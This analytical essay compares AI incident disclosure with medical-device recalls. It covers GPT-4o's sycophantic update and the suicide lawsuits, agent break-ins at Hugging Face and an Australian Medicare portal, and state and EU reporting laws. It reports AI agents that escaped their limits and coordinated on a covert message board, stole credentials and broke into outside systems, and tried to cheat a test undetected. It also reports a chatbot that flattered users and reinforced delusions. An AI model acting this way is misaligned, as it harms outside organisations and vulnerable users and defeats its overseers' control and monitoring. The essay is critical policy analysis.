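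OpenAI's A/B tests could not resolve the testers' concern, because such tests can show that people like a model without showing that it is good for them, and flattery is a fault that people may like. A company that cancelled a release whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little, but OpenAI also had a written standard for the model's behaviour, the Model Spec, which discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

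### Withdrawal and disclosure

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. That day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that recent updates had made the model too sycophantic. Late that night, to reduce the sycophancy, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

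Unlike Guidant, OpenAI could fix its product for everyone at once. It replaced a model that served 500 million people a week, and none of them had to do anything. A slow correction is therefore harder to excuse in AI than in implants, at least once a company recognizes the fault.

OpenAI was less open when it released the update. It made no announcement because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin", but he compared the longer account of May 2 to a good engineering report on a system failure (Willison, 2025).

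The second account deserves the praise. OpenAI volunteered that its testers had raised doubts and that it had overruled them, whereas an outside panel and prosecutors had to uncover similar facts about Guidant. OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, and to publish known limitations even for small updates. But it did not say how many testers had objected or whether it had looked for users who came to harm during those few days.

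### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Because he died before the update, their case concerns the earlier version of GPT-4o, which people had been using for months, and withdrawing the update could not have fixed the fault they allege.

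Adam's parents allege in their complaint that ChatGPT became his "confidant and therapist", Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported. They argue that OpenAI could have detected and stopped dangerous conversations, or sent them to a person for review. They say the company used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Their claims include defective design and failure to warn, according to MLex's *Matthew and Maria Raine*.

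The parents' most important allegation about what OpenAI knew is that its monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If so, OpenAI had an internal record of the danger before he died. That would not prove that any employee read the alerts, and the parents mainly argue that OpenAI built a system to detect danger but did not make it intervene. Similarly, Guidant's engineers counted failures in an internal file, but nobody was responsible for issuing a warning based on it.

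On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a post about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The company acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. This limitation mattered because a person who confides in a chatbot every night has long conversations. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time" but gave no date. A week later it announced further changes, including sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering and strengthening protections for teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

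In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The first two points bear directly on causation, and a jury should hear them. But a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still give dangerous answers in between. The argument about terms of use is weaker, since a company that offers a product to teenagers should expect some of them to break its rules, particularly when they are in distress.

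### From one lawsuit to 33

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, and the plaintiffs' lawyers asked a court to group the suits with the Raines' case. Five of these eight cases concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In the other three, the plaintiffs sought compensation for psychological harm to themselves.

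The lawyers argued that ChatGPT remembered intimate details, imitated human empathy, affirmed what users felt, encouraged them to keep talking and was available at all hours, and that this combination made vulnerable people dependent on it and could reinforce delusions. In February, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to group the cases, which the Raines had opposed, and included four newer ones (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order re*, 2026). His order also barred new motions over evidence until a judge took charge of the group, which shows how grouping cases can delay the release of internal documents.

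By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules on defective products. If the court agrees, the families would have to rely mainly on negligence, which requires showing that OpenAI was careless.

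Another suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause the suit while related state cases proceeded, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Like the order grouping the Californian suits, this ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to anyone's death.

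The state attorneys general who sued in October 2026 rely less on individual deaths. Bernard and Hendrix explain that their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. To show that the company misled people, the states cite the app's age ratings of 12 and over and 13 and over, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also say that whistleblowers had warned OpenAI of the dangers, and allege that sycophancy was a deliberate way to keep people using the product. OpenAI's account of the April update partly supports a milder version of the sycophancy charge, since the company did train the model on users' approval. But it does not show that OpenAI wanted the flattery, and the company's quick withdrawal of the update suggests that it did not.

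### How many users showed signs of distress

On October 27, 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental-health crisis. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also compared GPT-4o with an updated version of OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5, using clinicians' ratings of both models' answers in difficult conversations.

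| Possible sign in a conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Reduction in undesired answers, GPT-5 against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit signs | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% |

The percentages are small, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, as The Decoder noted. For suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% of 800 million is an estimated 1.2 million people a week. Adding up the three groups would count some people twice, because one person can show more than one sign.

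The true number could be quite different. OpenAI warned that a system sensitive enough to find rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 of every million users are planning suicide, and the system catches 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.07 percent of everyone else, that adds about 700 people. The system then flags about 1,500 people, or 0.15 percent of users, but nearly half of them are false alarms and it has missed 200 people in danger. OpenAI did not publish its system's error rates, so outsiders cannot correct the estimate.

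The comparison with GPT-4o suggests that a safer model was possible by late 2025, although the clinicians judging the answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI also estimated that its latest update had reduced unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm in actual use by 65 percent, but it did not publish the starting rate. That rate matters because so many people are in distress. A 65 percent cut would leave 3.5 percent of answers unsatisfactory if the earlier rate was 10 percent, and 0.35 percent if it was 1 percent.

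### Why the figures do not show causation

None of these figures shows that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. People have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and some probably open ChatGPT because they have nobody else to talk to. The 1.2 million figure is consistent with the chatbot having harmed none of these people, harmed many of them, or talked some of them out of suicide.

To estimate the model's effect, OpenAI would need to compare similar people who used different versions. Its A/B tests provide such groups, but the groups would have to be very large. Suppose 100,000 people use each version and the new one increases the number who show signs of suicidal planning by a tenth, from about 150 to 165. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of √(150 + 165), or about 18, so 15 extra cases would not show that the new version had an effect. With two million people in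 each group, the counts would be about 3,000 and 3,300. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 79, so 300 extra cases would be hard to attribute to chance.

Even a clear difference would need careful interpretation. More people might tell a warmer model about suicidal thoughts they already had, which would raise the count without making anyone worse. Transcripts also often don't show what happened to people afterwards. Nobody should test this by deliberately giving users a version that seems dangerous, but if OpenAI kept its records of past tests and updates, it could examine them without exposing anyone to new risk.

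Only OpenAI could compute the prevalence figures, because no one else had both the conversations and the number of people using ChatGPT. No outside body keeps a count like the one Australia's registry kept for the ASR hip, so the public learned how many users showed signs of distress only when OpenAI chose to publish an estimate.

### When OpenAI knew

The timeline of the April update is fairly clear, but the timeline of the wider danger to people in distress is not. The main dispute is over when OpenAI recognized that danger.

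| | April 2025 update | Wider risk to users in distress |
|---|---|---|
| First internal record | Before April 24, 2025, when testers raised doubts | Disputed; by early April 2025 if the Raines' account of the alerts is right |
| Recognition | By April 27, 2025 | Disputed; no later than May 2, 2025, when OpenAI wrote publicly about mental-health risks |
| Notice to a regulator | None known | None known |
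| Notice to users | From April 27, 2025 | General warning in May 2025; weakness in long conversations acknowledged in August |
| Public disclosure | Users' own complaints, then OpenAI from April 27 | The same posts; prevalence estimates in October 2025 |

Users noticed the fault in the GPT-4o update at about the same time as OpenAI did. Users can usually see when a chatbot has praised a terrible idea, whereas a patient cannot see a damaged wire inside a defibrillator. But the people most at risk are the least likely to notice, because someone who is becoming deluded may take the chatbot's agreement as proof that they are right.

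### Retiring a model that people loved

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested. Some preferred the older model for their work, and others described losing a friend. Within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI then made what would be called a correction for a medical device: it began sending sensitive conversations to safer models, even when they had started with a different model.

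In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that is still hundreds of thousands of people. Users again campaigned to keep the model, but this time OpenAI retired it.

Their objections deserve some weight, because pelvic slings helped many women, and a chatbot that harms some lonely people may comfort many others. But strong attachment is poor evidence of safety, because OpenAI counts exclusive attachment to a chatbot as a possible harm in itself. Attachment also makes withdrawing a model riskier, since the users who depend on it most may suffer most when it disappears. An implant patient who is happy with a recalled device can often keep it, but GPT-4o's users could not keep the model in ChatGPT once OpenAI removed it. The two weeks' notice in 2026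 was better than none, but short for someone who relied on the model every day.

Allegations continued after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, two months after the removal. His father alleges that the chatbot drew Mathias into bleak philosophical discussions without being prompted. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father says that "eudaimonia", the ancient Greek idea of a flourishing life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. According to the lawsuit, Mathias asked ChatGPT in late March whether he should kill himself, and it did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), say that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. The court has not tested these claims, but if they are true, the danger was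 not confined to GPT-4o.

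## When OpenAI told the victims of its agents' break-ins

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into other organizations' computers. The victims included Hugging Face, whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets, and the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the attack the same day it realized its agents were responsible. It took at least 29 days to tell the Australian agency.

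In both break-ins, OpenAI was running the agents internally, without all the safeguards it puts on its public models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A small minority used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its protections switched off for the test. The nearest equivalent among medical devices would be a prototype that injured a passer-by. The cases are therefore evidence of how OpenAI discloses harm, but they don't show how often its products cause it.

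### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In May and June OpenAI was training several research models whose agents were often supposed to work alone and without internet access. In late May an internal team saw an agent communicating with other agents through an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking ability and noticed the message board, but the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test.

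A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal service. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI shut the service down, told the software's developer about the flaw the agents had used, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

OpenAI wrote in its August 26 technical report that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders handling the July 5 incident. They repaired the software without understanding what the agents had been doing with it. Guidant made a similar mistake when it treated its short circuits as solved. At both companies, some employees had seen the important facts, but the people with authority to act had not connected them.

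OpenAI can fairly argue that the warning signs are easier to see in hindsight. Agents in training often behave strangely, and a company that stopped work every time would never finish training a model. That defence is reasonable for late May but weaker for July 5, when agents had seized control of one of OpenAI's own systems. The company's published verdicts differ slightly. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in a post the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have".

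### From recognition to disclosure in a day

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

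On July 19 another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials (keys that give access to accounts) among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that it had found the address of an OpenAI system during its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and told the public on July 21.

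*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reported that OpenAI waited five days after Hugging Face's announcement to confirm its role. OpenAI says it did not know about its role for the first four of those days. According to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and someone had alerted the FBI. This reflects badly on OpenAI's monitoring, but it does not suggest that the company was hiding what it knew.

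In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) admitted its models' role but did not mention the earlier warnings, and it called the main model "pre-release". A week later it clarified that this was a prototype it had never planned to release. Fortune (2026) reported that executives elsewhere in the industry demanded more detail and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In late July Hugging Face published a 23-page report on the attack, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post.

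OpenAI's full report came 36 days after its first admission. That is a reasonable wait for a technical study if the victim already knows the essentials, as Hugging Face did. OpenAI could also correct its description of the prototype later without obvious harm.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI also let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices examining its agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

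METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack. It also revised part of OpenAI's first explanation. In July OpenAI had written that the models wanted test solutions from Hugging Face. The reviewers thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat without getting caught.

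The reviewers did not examine whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. OpenAI limited the review period to June 26 to July 13, which left out the warnings in May. The agreed scope also excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out or check its claims. Guidant's outside panel, by contrast, had traced what the company's managers discussed and when.

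The public therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's account of who noticed what in May, June and early July. That account is believable because it embarrasses the company, and several OpenAI researchers told the reviewers that models had been making such message boards since at least May. But even if OpenAI was honest about the three warnings it missed, there may have been others.

The reviewers also had less independence than a legal right of entry would have given them. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the review. METR said that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in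 future had influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its findings. METR depends on AI developers for access, much as PIP's certifier depended on the manufacturer for fees.

Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the reviewers relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the reviewers did not catch for some time, and the reviewers could not rule out that the model had misled them. But they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI help.

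METR has argued for deeper investigations after such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data to see how often similar behaviour occurred. That would help show whether an incident was a rare accident or part of a pattern the developer could have spotted.

### Eighty-three days before an email to Medicare

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing its earlier training and testing. It found that its agents had also accessed the systems of four Australian public bodies. The most serious case involved Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI had asked a model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and broke into a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

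Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The break-in happened early on June 19 in Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12 and emailed Services Australia on September 10.

June 19 to August 12: 54 days

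August 12 to September 10: 29 days

OpenAI apparently did not know about the break-in during the first period, but it did during the second. The security team may have written its record before August 12, so the first period lasted at most 54 days and the second at least 29.

OpenAI apologized on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its wish to be thorough is understandable, since it was examining a huge number of past runs, and in some of the Australian cases it was hard to tell whether the agents had taken anything that was not already public.

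But Services Australia could not repair a weakness it did not know about, and someone with worse intentions might have found it too. Waiting did not make OpenAI's account reliable either. In its September 10 email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but it later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, in a statement that *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes. An early notice marked as preliminary would have been easier to correct.

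OpenAI had also shown in July that it could share partial findings quickly. In that case Hugging Face had already discovered and announced its break-in, whereas Services Australia depended on OpenAI to tell it about its own. A victim that doesn't know about a break-in has a greater need for a prompt warning. American device makers are not allowed to wait like this.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted much of this when he apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. "It is better to inform, even with partial information," he said (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He promised that OpenAI would notify affected organizations immediately and review its agents' activity back to November 2025. He also supported making such reports compulsory.

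OpenAI had sent the email to an address where members of the public could report security flaws. That is a sensible place for a researcher to report a vulnerability, but OpenAI was reporting that its own model had already broken into a system. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the method of notification unacceptable and complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

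OpenAI also had to decide which incidents were serious enough to disclose. It judged that its agents' activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its threshold, because it "seemed consistent with public access". The material they downloaded did appear to be public, but agents had also tried and failed to get around the institute's access controls. According to Information Age, the agent that broke into the Medicare portal had first tried unsuccessfully to get non-public data from the institute. For a medical device, a failure like this would be called a near miss, and the institute had good reason to want to know about it.

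### Delays inside the Australian government

Services Australia checked the public inbox once a day and found OpenAI's email on September 11, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Its security staff began testing the claim on Monday, September 14, and confirmed the flaw the next day. They then notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Guardian.

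The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the break-in until nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until September 22. Albanese announced the break-in about a day later. The released messages show that government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready.

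The agency sensibly checked an unexpected claim before alarming the prime minister, and it started fixing the problem while it checked. Waiting 12 days to call the company that had the evidence is harder to defend. OpenAI could have shortened the delay by telephoning a senior official, as could the government by giving AI developers an emergency contact. Still, nearly 12 of the 14 weeks between the break-in and the public announcement passed before OpenAI sent its email.

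| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First internal record | Late May 2026 for the warning signs; July 20 for evidence of the break-in | By August 12, 2026 |
| Recognition | July 20 | By August 12 |
| Notice to a regulator | Reported to the EU's AI Office | None known apart from the email to Services Australia |
| Notice to those exposed | July 20, after Hugging Face had found the break-in itself | September 10 |
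| Public disclosure | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI | September 23 by the prime minister, in New York |

### How other developers disclosed break-ins

Other companies' agents also broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organizations, and later published a detailed report. It did not name the organizations, which may have protected them from embarrassment or further attacks but makes it hard for outsiders to check how quickly Anthropic told them. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that Anthropic would have notified the government of a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had found no unauthorized access to Australian government websites, so it had no such breach to report.

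Google was slower to inform the public. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google disclosed the hacks nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Guidant had also waited to disclose until a newspaper became involved. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

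By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so they were more than three months old by then. No US federal law clearly required these companies to report such break-ins, though the EU's AI Office has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face case.

OpenAI found the 19 published cases by searching its past records, and a developer that never looked would have fewer to publish. It would therefore be unfair to conclude from the count that OpenAI's agents are the most dangerous. The count would be more useful alongside the number of agent runs OpenAI searched and the share of known incidents its search could detect.

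### Three causes of delay

A developer may disclose an incident late because it failed to detect the incident, did not understand what it had detected, or understood but did not tell anyone. All three happened at OpenAI in 2026, and each needs a different remedy.

OpenAI did not detect the break-in in the Medicare case for 54 days, so a reporting deadline would not have helped during that time. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before that attack. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

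In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI mostly failed to understand what it had detected. More alerts might not have helped, since staff had investigated one on June 27 and let the test continue. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must hear about a warning and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This should interrupt some tests unnecessarily, but pausing a test does far less harm than a break-in at another company.

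The last 29 days before the Medicare email are the clearest case of understanding a problem without disclosing it. Guidant and DePuy also kept quiet about problems they understood, but they were still selling the affected products. OpenAI had no sales of this model to protect, and its explanation that it wanted to finish investigating is plausible. Still, Services Australia spent those weeks unaware of a weakness that OpenAI had already documented. This is the delay that a legal deadline can shorten most directly, provided the law covers such incidents and does not let the company wait for a complete explanation.

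## Laws that require AI developers to report incidents

California and the European Union already require developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents to a government. New York and Illinois will do so from January 1, 2027. All four set shorter deadlines than the 30 days that American device makers usually get. But the state laws probably do not cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU law does.

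### Who reports, to whom and how fast

California acted first, passing *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The three laws share most of their wording. They apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is "large" if its revenue was above $500 million in the previous year.

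The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets fixed deadlines for reporting these incidents.

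Article 73 requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gave August 2026 as the article's starting date. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so Article 73 does not cover any systems yet. The EU did not postpone Article 55.

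| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, Article 55 and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Awareness date | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | When it has facts supporting a reasonable belief | When it learns that its model was involved |
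| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Made public | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | The same from 2028 | The same from 2029 | Nothing routinely |
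| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 53 does not define "discovering". A developer could argue that it had not discovered an incident until it finished investigating, which is roughly how OpenAI explained its delay in telling Australia about the Medicare break-in. New York and Illinois leave less room for this argument, because their 72-hour deadline starts running once the developer has learned enough to form a "reasonable belief". The FDA's test for device makers is similar, but it counts what any employee knows, while the state laws do not specify whose knowledge counts. The difference would matter at a company like OpenAI, where staff saw warning signs weeks before its leaders understood them.

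None of the state laws requires a developer to tell the victim. If they had covered the Medicare break-in, and the deadlines had run from the security team's record of August 12, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 15 under New York's rule or August 27 under California's. OpenAI actually emailed Services Australia on September 10. But the earlier report would have gone to a state office. California's office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The law does not mention foreign governments or private companies, so Services Australia might still have heard nothing.

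Members of the public can also report incidents to the states, so a victim like Hugging Face could file its own report. The state offices must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

Each state keeps the incident reports secret by exempting them from its public-records law, and produces a yearly summary with the names removed. Outsiders will not be able to compare developers, much as surgeons could not compare stapler brands while the FDA kept many reports out of MAUDE, its public database.

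State penalties are also lighter than they look. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the states can fine only the large ones that don't. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company it can fine. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes the EU's ceiling, which is 3 percent of annual turnover for any company with turnover above €500 million.

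### Waiting for harm

American medical device makers must report a malfunction even if it hurt nobody, as long as a recurrence would be likely to cause serious harm. The state AI laws mostly require developers to report an incident only after harm has occurred.

All three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, as any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
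2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

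The EU's definition of a serious incident has no minimum number of victims. It covers an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

| Event | US device rule | The three state laws | EU, Article 55 and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product may have contributed to one death | Report | Report only if the death results from loss of control or from interference with the weights | Report |
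| A fault hurt nobody but could do serious harm next time | Report | Report only if the model deceived its developer and the other conditions of the fourth trigger apply | Track as a near miss, with no separate report |
| A thief copies the model's weights, but nobody is hurt | Not applicable | No report | Report under the Code |
| An agent breaks into another company's systems, but nobody is hurt | Not applicable | No report unless damage exceeds $1 billion or the fourth trigger applies | Disputed under the act; the Code covers serious cyberattacks |

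These thresholds produce odd results. Suppose an AI agent shuts down the billing systems of 200 hospitals, costing each $4 million but injuring no patients. The total damage is $800 million, so the developer would not have to report it in California unless the model had also deceived the developer. The developer also would not have to report the theft of its most powerful model until somebody was hurt, when a warning would be much less useful.

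The lawsuits over suicides also fall outside the state laws. The 33 suits are separate, so they don't count as a single incident with more than 50 victims, and a chatbot that gives a distressed teenager dangerous answers has not escaped its developer's control in any ordinary sense. A device maker that learned of one such death through a lawsuit would have to consider whether its product might have contributed and, if so, report the death. The EU definition is much closer to the device rule because one death can be enough.

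The EU's treatment of near misses is weaker. Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act never mentions them but the Code does. Developers who sign the Code must reassess their safety plans if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report on a serious incident must also include any connected patterns the developer has noticed, such as data on near misses. This gives developers a reason to keep good records, but the AI Office may not see them until something serious has happened. Guidant also kept a file on short circuits in its devices, but the file didn't help patients while it stayed inside the company.

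### Would the state laws have covered the break-ins?

Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November 2026 that no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met the states' definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the Hugging Face attack to explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, which rules out the first three triggers. The fourth could apply, but each of its conditions is open to dispute.

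The first question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. They bypassed restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen information, but they may just have been using every available means to solve the task. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before METR's reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test without getting caught. That finding makes the case for deception much stronger.

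The attack also had to happen outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour. It probably did, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability in a closed environment and did not intend them to attack a real company. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes its actions potentially more dangerous, and that the break-in fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

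A company has to report only if all three conditions hold, so moderate doubt about each one makes it seriously doubtful that the company has to report. If its lawyer thought each condition had a 70 percent chance of applying, and the conditions were independent, the chance that the company had to report would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent.

The definition is also somewhat circular, as Arnold and Llerena argue. A regulator often needs details of an incident to judge whether the model was deceptive or the risk had grown, but it gets those details only if the developer has already decided that one of these was true. Device law avoids much of this problem by presuming that a malfunction will recur.

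Even a compulsory report might have revealed little. The states require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know whether similar incidents had happened before and how quickly OpenAI had alerted those affected. OpenAI answered the first question in August by describing the warnings it had missed since May, but no state law had required it to answer.

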